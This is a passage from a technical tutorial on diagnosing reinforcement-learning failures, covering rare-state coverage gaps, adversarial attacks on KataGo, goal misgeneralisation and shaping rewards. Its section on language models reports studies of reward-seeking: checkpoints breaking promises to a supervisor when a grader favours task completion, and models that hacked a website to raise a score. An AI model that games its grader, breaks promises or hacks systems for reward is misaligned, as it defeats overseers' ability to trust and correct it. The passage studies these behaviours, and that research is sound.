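The inner sum is the change that would improve the policy's choice in one state. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The visit count $n(s)$ multiplies that change, so if a policy makes the same mistake in two states but reaches one a thousand times less often, the rarer state has a thousandth of the influence on training.

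Training also reinforces a good action more slowly when the policy seldom tries it. Suppose the policy stores a separate preference for every action in every state and converts the preferences into probabilities with a softmax. The gradient for a single preference is then $n(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$, so for the same advantage, an action that the policy takes 1% of the time gets a hundredth of the gradient it would get if the policy took it every time.

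The *performance difference lemma* shows how little a mistake in a rare state costs on average. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_s n_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_{\pi}(s,a).$$

It can be derived by summing $\gamma^t\,(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t))$ over the steps of a rollout of the new policy, where $V$ is the old policy's value function. The $V$ terms cancel in pairs, leaving the return minus $V(s_0)$, and each term in brackets is on average the advantage of the action taken.

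Let $\pi$ be a sound policy and let $\pi'$ be identical except for a blunder in one state. A policy's average advantage over itself is zero, so every other state contributes nothing to the sum. The loss in expected return therefore equals the expected number of visits to the bad state times the advantage lost on each visit.

Suppose a robot reaches some state once in 100,000 rollouts, or about ten times in a million training rollouts. If it crashes there and each crash reduces the return by 100 points, the crashes lower its mean return by 0.001 (ignoring discounting). If returns vary between rollouts with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the mean over $N$ rollouts is $10/\sqrt{N}$. A difference of 0.001 then equals two standard errors only when $N$ is 400 million, which is 400 times the number of training rollouts. Comparing the robot with a repaired version would take 800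 million rollouts of each. But if rollouts start from the bad state, each crash puts the return ten standard deviations below normal, so a handful of rollouts would reveal the problem.

Ten visits to the state may be too few for the robot to learn the right action. If it takes that action 5% of the time there, the chance that it never tries the action in ten visits is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

### Why the policy can do worse than guess

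With so little training in a state, one might expect the policy to act more or less at random there. In practice it often acts confidently and wrongly, partly because a neural network shares its parameters between states. An update in a common state also changes the action probabilities in rare ones. This usually helps, since similar states tend to call for similar actions, but it hurts when a rare state looks like a common one and needs a different response. Suppose an update in a common state moves the preferences in a rare state by only 1% as much as an update in the rare state would. If the common state comes up 100,000 times as often and its updates all push the same way, it outweighs the rare state's own experience by a thousand to one. (The imbalance shrinks once the policy has mastered the common state and updates there become small.)

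In *FAR*, Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms trained to imitate human or scripted demonstrations, which rarely include the aftermath of a missed grasp or a dropped object. On six simulated tasks, the arms succeeded in 47% of first attempts. When they could try up to five times without anyone resetting the scene, success rose only to 59%, compared with about 95% if the attempts had been independent. The lack of post-failure states in training may not explain the whole gap, because some scenes are harder than others and a failed attempt can leave the scene in a worse state. But Hao and colleagues found that rerunning the same policy often repeats the same mistake.

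Another problem affects algorithms that estimate a value for every action, as *Q-learning* does. They update the value of an action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state $s'$. If the policy has never tried some of those actions, the network extrapolates their values, and the maximum tends to select whichever one it overrates most. This is *extrapolation error*. Suppose there are ten actions in $s'$, all truly worth 0, and that the policy has tried one and the network's estimates for the other nine are off by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. On average the highest estimate will be about 7 points too high, and the update passes that error back to earlier states.

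If the policy can reliably reach $s'$ through its own actions, the overestimate leads it there and experience corrects the error. If the policy reaches $s'$ only through bad luck, training may never correct the error. Algorithms that learn a single value for each state avoid taking a maximum over untried actions, but their value for an unvisited state is still a guess.

Hao and colleagues reduce extrapolation error with implicit Q-learning, which estimates a state's value from the actions in the data. If an action turns out better than the current estimate by $u$, the method penalises the error by $\tau u^2$, and if it turns out worse by $u$, by $(1-\tau)u^2$. At $\tau = 0.9$ the better actions count nine times as much, so the estimate moves towards the value of the best action in the data. This gives more cautious values, but it cannot reveal a good action that is missing from the data.

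Finally, visit counts change as the policy improves. Early in training, the warehouse robot often bumps into shelves and gets plenty of practice in backing away from them. Later it seldom touches a shelf, and updates from other states can slowly overwrite what it learned. The final policy can therefore handle a state badly even if the log contains thousands of visits to it.

Something similar happens in games when a program trains against itself, because its opponents become as specialised as it is. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several ways of training agents for a card game, which differed in how often the agents played fixed opponents and earlier copies of themselves. Agents that played fixed opponents in almost 60% of their games late in training did best against all four outsiders (a random player, a hand-written program and two language models), but ranked near the bottom in a playoff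 between the trained agents. Agents whose training differed from theirs in a single setting did worse against every outsider, though the researchers had not recorded how often these agents played fixed opponents.

### What superhuman Go programs had not learned

The strongest evidence that high average skill can hide such gaps comes from the board game Go, in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the best open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. One part of its network proposes moves, another estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead before each move. Its public training run has produced about 95 million games since November 2020.

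Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first attacker led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured all of it. It used about 14% of KataGo's training compute and won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo far stronger than any human.

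The attacker loses to amateur Go players but beats KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until just before it lost the ring of stones, sometimes until one move before. Deeper search helped only partly, because it relies on the same faulty estimates. Even when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games.

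The reward cannot explain this blunder, since KataGo is rewarded for winning and the blunder loses the game. Lack of practice is a better explanation, because large rings seldom arise when KataGo plays itself. In terms of the rate formula, the situation is very rare in ordinary play, but KataGo almost always responds wrongly when it occurs. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in years of play by professionals and hobbyists against KataGo.

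From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. The old attacker then won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that examined just 32 positions per move. But after further training against the new networks, the attacker won 47% of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

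In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. In the first, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's training games played against the latest attacker. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained the transformer from scratch on games it played against itself. In the table, the figures for the undefended and May 2023 networks come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

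| Program under attack | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practised on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
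| KataGo, May 2024, more practice | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker against the nine-round defender almost never won once the defender searched more deeply, while the undefended KataGo had no such protection. But Tseng and colleagues could always train a new attacker that beat the defended program, often with a small fraction of the computing power that had gone into that program. The rings in the successful attacks differed mainly in their size and the shape of the stones inside them. Humans find these variants about equally easy to handle, but the programs' practice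 on one kind did not reliably carry over to another.

KataGo's mistake in the "gift" attack looks like carry-over from common positions. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, playing as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. This rule almost never affects the best move in other positions, and the same pattern of stones is usually harmless.

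The design of the network also matters. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks trained on the same million human games, one purely convolutional and one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network cut the probability of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%. Since both networks had the same data, what a policy does in a rare state depends on how it generalises as well as on which states it has visited. But the test used fixed games, so the mixed network may still be vulnerable to an attacker retrained against it, as KataGo's first defence turned out to be.

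### Counting visits

For a suspected coverage failure, the investigator should first count how often training came near the saved states. In a small grid, looking up each state in the log is enough. A robot with continuous positions and speeds never returns to exactly the same state, so the investigator has to divide the state space into cells and count visits to each saved state's cell, or count the logged states within some distance of it. If the logs contain only summaries, rerunning saved versions of the policy from ordinary starts gives a rough estimate of which states each version visited during training.

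When states are too complex for distances to mean much, as with camera images, a novelty score can replace the count. *Random network distillation* uses two neural networks. The first, $g$, has random weights that never change. The second, $f$, learns to reproduce the output of $g$ on the states that training visits. The score is

$$\text{novelty}(s) = \lVert f(s) - g(s) \rVert ,$$

which is small where $f$ has had practice and usually large where it has not.

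A high novelty score doesn't mean that the policy will fail. Römer, Kobras and colleagues point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) that novelty detectors react to any new situation, including those the policy handles well. Their own system predicts a failure only if the observations stay unfamiliar for some time and the robot's proposed actions are also widely scattered. This rule suits their aim of avoiding false alarms on robots trained by imitation, but it would work poorly for diagnosis, because a policy that confidently carries over the wrong action would not trigger it. As KataGo's certainty of victory illustrates, a policy can be confident in situations it hasn't practised.

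Visit counts need a comparison group. If a warehouse robot circles in states it visited about ten times each during training, the investigator should check how it behaves in other states with about ten visits. If it handles nearly all of those well, rarity alone is a weak explanation for the circling.

A high visit count can also mislead. It may group together states that differ in something important, so that a dock with a forklift in front of it counts as an ordinary dock. The visits may all date from early in training, so it helps to plot them over time. The policy may also have visited the state often but never tried the right action, so the investigator should count actions as well as states.

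A policy can learn the wrong thing about a state even when training visits it often. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) trained a self-play program on two small games with exact solutions. In some positions, the player to move would have lost under perfect play but won because its opponent, a copy of itself, also made mistakes. The program then learned from wins in losing positions. More visits would not correct that error until the opponent improved.

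### Comparing seeds and value networks

The next test is to retrain the policy with other seeds under the same reward, then start each copy from the saved states. If a state comes up about once per training run on average, roughly 37% of runs will never reach it, and in the rest the policy may or may not find the right action. A coverage failure therefore often produces behaviour that varies between seeds. One copy of the robot might circle, another might stop, and a third might deliver the crate.

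The investigator should also rerun the original policy from the saved states. The investigator saved those states because that policy failed there, and some of those failures happened by chance. Suppose every seed circles in 10% of runs from some state. If the investigator treats the original failure as a 100% failure rate and compares it with 10% for the other seeds, the seeds will seem to differ when they don't.

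Seeds can agree even when there is a coverage failure, because all copies learn from similar experience and can fill the same gap in the same way. Wang and colleagues' attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that had trained separately. A human expert who had studied the attacker's games beat Leela Zero with the same ring strategy. Tseng and colleagues' transformer shared the weakness, although it had a different architecture and had trained only on its own games. Disagreement between seeds is ambiguous because reward-neutral behaviour also varies from seed to seed. If the copies without the behaviour earned a higher return, that would point towards a coverage failure.

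An easier test is to train several value networks on the same logged experience from different initial weights and measure how much their estimates differ at the saved states. The networks should give similar estimates where data are plentiful, but each extrapolates differently where data are scarce. Because the absolute size of the spread depends on the scale of the rewards, investigators should compare it with the spread in common states and in rare states that the policy handles well.

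The networks can all be wrong together because they share data and usually a design. If they also learn from one another's estimates, they share errors too. Networks that all give the warehouse robot a 99% chance of delivering may have carried over the same value from an ordinary dock. Römer and colleagues cite earlier work in which random network distillation did better than such ensembles, so running both is worthwhile. Randomness in the outcomes can also cause a large spread. If a state leads to a delivery half the time and a crash the other half, networks with a moderate amount of data may still disagree about its value. A large spread is still useful evidence of missing data, but a small spread is only weak evidence that there was enough.

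### Restarting training from the state

The most direct test is to continue training from the saved states under the same reward and see whether the behaviour disappears. If a state normally comes up ten times in a million rollouts, starting 1% of them from that state raises the count to about 10,000 and multiplies the state's weight in the policy gradient by about a thousand.

Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, built a training method, RARE, around restarts of this kind. During training, RARE stores states that score high on novelty or whose value estimate differs sharply from the one implied by the next reward and the next state's value. At regular intervals, it runs the current policy many times from each stored state to measure its performance. It then estimates the *regret*, which is the best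 performance seen so far from similar states minus the current performance, and trains more often from high-regret states. It also continues to train from ordinary starts so that the policy's performance from them does not decline.

Gros and colleagues tested RARE on a simulated racetrack, where a car has to reach the finish without hitting a wall. In one example, a car trained with ordinary deep Q-learning, always from the starting line, finished with a probability of 0.50. Go-Explore, an earlier method that returns to rarely seen states, reached 0.65, and RARE reached 0.74. In a grid world with moving obstacles and a door, ordinary deep Q-learning never found the goal and RARE did. The reward was the same for all the methods, so much of the poor performance under ordinary training came from where the cars had practised. The reported averages leave out training runs that never reached the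 goal. A diagnosis should include those runs, because they may be the clearest coverage failures.

Restarts used for diagnosis can be simpler. The investigator splits the saved states into a practice set and a test set, then continues training one copy of the policy, starting some of its rollouts from the practice set. A second copy gets the same amount of extra training from ordinary starts only. Both copies keep the same algorithm, discount factor and reward, including any shaping terms, since these can also affect which states training visits. If only the first copy stops showing the behaviour from the test states, and its return from those states rises, a coverage failure is likely. If the behaviour becomes more common and return rises with it, the reward probably favours the behaviour.

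The restored state has to be complete. If it leaves out the robot's speed, or the internal memory of a policy that has one, the behaviour can vanish for reasons unrelated to training. It also has to include the time remaining. If the robot normally arrives with ten seconds left but restarts with a full minute, circling may affect its return quite differently. Restoring the state is easier with a language model, because the prompt and the text so far make up the whole state. On a physical robot, or in a simulator that cannot load a saved state, Gros and colleagues suggest first training a separate policy to steer to the state.

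If the behaviour persists after the restarts, the cause may be something other than the reward. By the end of training many policies have almost stopped exploring, so the robot may repeat the old mistake 10,000 times without trying the alternative. Forcing some random actions at the start of each restarted rollout tests for this. The robot's sensors may also be unable to distinguish the bad state from an ordinary one. It may also be impossible to do better from that state. Gros and colleagues designed a racetrack with narrow passages where the car's accelerator failed at random, which limited how well any policy could do from there. A version of their method without the regret estimate kept training in those passages after there was little left to gain.

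The opposite error is to accept a repair that covers only the practised states. KataGo's training on ring positions was in effect a very large restart test under an unchanged reward. The old attacker stopped winning, but attacks using slightly different rings still worked. The test set should therefore include both held-out states from the original search and states from a new search against the retrained policy.

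Even a complete repair does not prove that rarity was the only cause. Suppose the warehouse robot circles because it learned to react to the forklift. Restarting it beside a forklift at a free dock would also stop the circling, because this gives the robot the experience it lacked, in which driving straight in earns more than waiting. The investigator therefore has to test the original policy with and without the forklift.

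## Checking whether the behaviour depends on a learned condition

A policy can come to depend on any feature that regularly accompanied reward in training. If forklifts and busy docks always went together in training, as in the earlier warehouse example, "loop when the dock is busy" and "loop when there is a forklift" would have led to the same actions and reward, so nothing in training would have favoured the intended rule. The two rules lead to different actions only when a forklift is beside a free dock, or when the dock is busy without one.

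Which rule the policy learns depends partly on how strongly each feature affects the network. In a simplified robot, let $p$ be the probability of looping and let its log-odds, $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$, be

$$z = -5 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 ,$$

where $x_1$ is the signal from the forklift and $x_2$ the signal from a lamp that lights up when the dock is busy. Suppose the forklift fills much of the camera image, so that $x_1 = 3$ when it is there, while the small lamp gives only $x_2 = 1$. Both signals are otherwise 0. Each training update changes a weight in proportion to its signal, so if both weights start at zero and the constant stays fixed, $w_1$ grows three times as fast as $w_2$. By the time training has raised $z$ from −5 to 5 in scenes with both features, the weights are 3 and 1. The forklift then contributes 9 of the 10 points and the lamp contributes 1. This robot loops in 98% of runs with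 a forklift beside a free dock, and in only 2% of runs with a busy dock and no forklift.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests two further reasons why a policy might learn a stand-in for the intended goal. The stand-in may be a simpler feature, or it may come up more often during training than the goal itself.

### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration is the coin-collecting agent mentioned earlier, from the same paper. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward. In every training level, it lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. The reward was correct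 throughout, and the paper's examples of goal misgeneralisation occurred across several seeds.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so a success rate means little without a baseline. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The original researchers made a similar comparison by measuring how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin a little less often than the invisible one, so they may not have ignored it completely.

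The researchers then broke the link between the coin and the end of the level by placing the coin randomly in some training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and more random levels reduced it further. If an agent that ignores the coin hits it about half the time, it loses about 5 points in a random level, or 0.1 points per level averaged over all training levels when 2% are random. That small loss was evidently enough to change the agent's behaviour, perhaps because running right already took it through the whole level and it only had to learn to stop for the coin.

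Less drastic variation can also work. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, originally in the top right corner, it kept relying on that location until the researchers scattered the cheese over quite a large region around the corner. This is probably because heading for the corner remained a good way to find cheese nearby. An investigator who looks for training examples that break a correlation should therefore check whether the shortcut fails in them.

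A learned condition can also look like the result of a shaping reward. In another game from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so it was always worth collecting one. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent still collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, which wasted time and lowered its discounted return. The reward code contained no bonus for keys, though somebody who saw only the final behaviour might look for one.

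A policy's value estimates do not reliably show what the policy responds to. In CoinRun, the part of the network that estimates value and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies for the coin.

### Orderly preferences that the reward never asked for

CoinRun is one example of a policy learning a wrong goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether one can predict such goals from how a policy was trained. They used small mazes, each containing a goal object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, every other step gave −0.1, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps.

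Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of four shapes and three colours. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second goal, which brought the total to 108 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. For the test, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added two new shapes and one new colour, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, about 3 million episodes in total.

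Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent prefers object $A$ to object $B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}} .$$

This is a demanding assumption because the choice rates for two pairs can determine the rate for a third. An agent that picks a cross over a ring 73% of the time and a ring over a diamond 73% of the time should pick the cross over the diamond 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs, whereas guessing would be right for about half.

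Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. The cross shape had the most influence and the colour black the least. The maze agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* favoured colour instead. After training to reach a yellow line, they chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. The two studies used different objects and mazes, so neither supports a general rule about which feature a policy will learn.

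Agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first goal after the second stage of training, even if the second goal did not share them. This makes sense because these agents never encountered the first goal during the second stage, so pursuing it never lowered their reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's other feature.

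To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a simple model that they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each shape and colour, and simulates how training changes them. The value of an object is the sum of the contributions from its shape and its colour. Training on a goal raises its value $v$ until it reaches a fixed target, and stronger features receive a larger share of the increase. If $\tau$ is the weight on a term that rewards randomness in the agent's choices, training pushes $v$ in proportion to

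$$(1 - \tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1 - \sigma(v)),$$

where $\sigma(v) = 1/(1 + e^{-v})$ is the probability of reaching the goal. The push stops at $v = 1/\tau$, which is the target.

In a made-up case, the target is 5 and shape is twice as strong as colour. As with the forklift and the lamp, the shares are proportional to the square of the strength, so shape gets four fifths of every increase. Training on a red cross gives the cross shape a value of 4 and red a value of 1. The agent then trains on a red ring, which already has a value of 1 because it is red. The remaining 4 points add 3.2 to the ring shape and 0.8 to red, raising red to 1.8. The agent now values the red ring at 5 and the red cross at $4 + 1.8 = 5.8$. The model predicts that the agent will choose the cross over the ring about 69% of the time, even though its latest training was entirely on rings.

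The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 adjustable constants, which are the same for all agents. Brown and Young fitted them to 298 agents, including some that had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage still predicted the preferences of agents with two. Versions that used only the last goal did worse. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

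The study used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single seed for each agent, so patterns across many agents are more reliable than a difference between any two. The model also relies on a short, known list of features whose values are added together. Nobody has such a list for a robot with a camera or a language model, and a behaviour may require two features together.

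Even so, the study undermines the assumption that orderly behaviour reflects what the reward favoured. In the mazes, the agents chose consistently between objects, although their reward had never depended on that choice. If a robot circles smoothly and consistently in an unfamiliar state, the reward may have favoured circling, but the circling can equally come from features that the policy learned to value elsewhere.

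### When the condition is a belief about the grader

With a language model, the condition can be absent from the prompt. During reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually automated, scores the model's answers. A capable model can form beliefs about what the grader rewards and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on such beliefs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model is hard to distinguish from one that follows the developers' wishes.

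To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, from a fictional world in which the grader rewards a particular coding style. They did not describe the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognise it as a test. The documents covered only what the grader rewards, not how AI models respond, so the model could not copy the response from them.

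An early version of the experiment, which changed beliefs about one party at a time, failed when the researchers tried it on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party. One of these models was supposed to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading documents that said EU law required comprehensions, a way of building lists in code, it concluded that the leadership must support EU law and started writing comprehensions. OpenAI points out that the documents could also simply make comprehensions more salient.

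Højmark and colleagues therefore set two parties against each other. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies write comprehensions, the gap is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

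and a positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the users. On short Python tasks, this version correctly identified the party that each of the deliberately trained models had learned to please.

The researchers then applied the method to several checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They averaged the results over three neutral style choices and 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, more strongly on some tasks than others. The gap between two parties other than the grader, such as users and the leadership, stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

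In a further experiment on honesty, the model had promised a supervisor something and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time with the first set and 9% with the second, while an early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Switching from the second set to the first multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training and by about 2 early on.

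Each rate came from about 300 runs, so sampling error can't explain the late gap. The wording of the documents might explain some of it. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, and the researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. They matched the documents for length, tone and variety, but could not rule out every difference of this kind. The results also apply only to the kinds of task they tested.

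For diagnosis, it matters whether training rewarded the behaviour itself or the model worked out that the behaviour would earn reward. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, a post by one of the study's researchers, Meinke (2026) calls unintended behaviour that earns high reward *reward-hacking* and shows that it can occur with or without reward-seeking. A boat in a racing game that circles to collect points is reward-hacking but has no concept of a grader. A language model that considers faking a test result and refrains because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended. Meinke also mentions models that hacked into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, in pursuit of a high score, and argues that training had surely never rewarded that hack. If so, an investigator who searched the training logs for similar hacks that earned reward would find none,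 and might wrongly conclude that reward played no part in the behaviour.

Meinke writes that models now tend to become reward-seeking, but a replication reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) did not find the increase in grader-following. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developer, the research institute Ai2, has published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards (RLVR). The design was broadly the same, with invented documents about the preferences of the grader and of another party, such as users or the law.

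The difference may arise because Olmo had too little reinforcement learning, or the wrong kind. If reward-seeking builds up gradually, as it seemed to in o3, a longer run might produce it. Olmo 3.1 Think offers a way to check this. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this later version continued the same run for another 21 days on 224 graphics processors.

The models' training before reinforcement learning also differed. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, whereas Olmo was trained first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, Olmo's tendency to mention that it was being tested rose during the first stage, fell sharply during the second, and rose again during reinforcement learning (RLVR). So reinforcement learning did change how Olmo responds to tests, but noticing a test is a different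 behaviour from obeying the grader.

It is also possible that the method works less well on Olmo. The documents can reveal reward-seeking only if the model believes them, recalls them while coding, and connects the fictional grader with the one that scored it. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low in some coding tasks even with their own models. A useful control would be to train a copy of Olmo to seek high scores from its grader and test whether the method detects this. If it does, the negative result for ordinary Olmo would be much more convincing. For now, I expect the answer to vary between models, so an investigator shouldn't assume that the results for o3 or Olmo apply to another model.

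### Changing one feature at a time

When the suspected condition is visible in the scene or the prompt, the test is simpler. The investigator restarts the original policy from the saved states, changes only one feature, and compares how often the behaviour occurs with and without the change. The investigator should not train the policy further between runs, since that would change the policy under test.

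The investigator should both remove the forklift from states where the robot circles and add one to states where the robot normally delivers. If removing the forklift stops the circling, the circling depended on something about the forklift in those states. If adding a forklift starts the circling, the forklift is enough to cause it there.

Removing an object to test whether a behaviour depends on it usually changes other things too. Taking away a forklift, for example, also clears floor space, removes a shadow and may open a shorter route to the dock. A stack of crates of the same size is a good replacement because it blocks the same space. If the robot also circles the crates, it is probably responding to an obstacle rather than to forklifts. The replacement should be something the robot saw often in training, because an unfamiliar object may cause a new problem.

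Rewording a prompt can by itself change a language model's behaviour substantially, as happened with the rephrased harmful requests. The investigator should therefore write several versions of the prompt with the feature and several without it, and check whether the behaviour differs more between the two groups than within them. A behaviour can also spread beyond the condition in which it was learned, as the creature metaphors spread beyond one ChatGPT personality, so removing the feature may make the behaviour rarer without eliminating it.

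Each comparison needs many rollouts, ideally from many saved states, because a thousand rollouts from one state give a precise estimate for that state only. Using the same random numbers in the runs with and without the feature helps, because the robot then meets the same moving vehicles and sensor noise in both. The investigator should then repeat the test on policies trained from other seeds. If all of them circle near forklifts, the cause is probably in the shared training set-up. If only one does, chance may have determined which of several linked features it picked up.

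If there are many candidate features, the investigator can replace half of them with their values from an ordinary run, keep the half whose replacement stops the behaviour, and repeat. This narrows 16 candidates to one in four rounds if a single feature is responsible. If replacing each half on its own stops the behaviour, the behaviour depends on features from both. Testing features individually takes longer and produces more false alarms. On average, one in 20 irrelevant features will appear to matter in a test at the 5% level, so a positive result needs confirmation on new states.

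### Crossing two features

Changing one feature cannot settle which of two linked features the policy uses. In the warehouse, the forklift and the busy dock went together in training, so the investigator needs all four combinations. Suppose the simplified robot runs 200 times in each and loops this often:

| | Dock free | Dock busy |
|---|---|---|
| No forklift | 1 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Forklift present | 196 of 200 | 199 of 200 |

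Adding a forklift raises the looping rate by 97.5 percentage points whether the dock is free or busy. Making the dock busy raises it by only 1.5 points, with or without a forklift. When there is no forklift, that is the difference between one loop and four, or about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The robot has learned to loop when a forklift is present, and whether the dock is busy has little or no effect.

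The table also shows a failure that nobody had reported. When the dock is busy and there is no forklift, the robot should wait, but it waits in only four of 200 runs. In the others it presumably drives into an occupied dock. A learned condition often makes a behaviour occur when it shouldn't and fail to occur when it should. Finding the predicted second error is good evidence for the explanation, since the investigator wasn't looking for it when the case began.

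A behaviour can also depend on a combination of two features. Suppose every forklift in training carried a flashing yellow light, and the investigator now tests forklifts and lights separately beside a free dock. The robot circles in 196 of 200 runs with both, in four with an unlit forklift, in six with a light on a post, and in none without either. An investigator who had removed only the light or only the forklift would have blamed whichever one they removed. If the two effects simply added up on the log-odds scale, the robot would circle in about 15% of runs with both (after adding one success and one failure to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero). The actual rate is 98%, so the policy responds mainly to the combination. A model like Brown and Young's, which adds up the values of features, would not capture this.

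A crossed test identifies what the policy responds to, but the reward may still be part of the reason for the behaviour. The investigator should therefore record both the behaviour and the return under the training reward in all four cells. When a forklift is present and the dock is free, the robot may deliver too rarely for a fair comparison, so the investigator should also force some deliveries from the same states. If circling earns less return than delivering there, the robot is following a learned condition against its own reward. If circling earns more, removing the forklift would only hide the problem, and the next step is to find which reward terms favour the loop.

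## Checking whether a shaping reward pays for the behaviour

A shaping term rewards steps that designers usually want only because they help complete the task. If a policy can collect those rewards without finishing the task, training may teach it to do so. An investigator can often check for this with arithmetic before running new training.

### Bicycles and boats that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. By their account, quoted in *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021), the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal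 and received no penalty on the other half.

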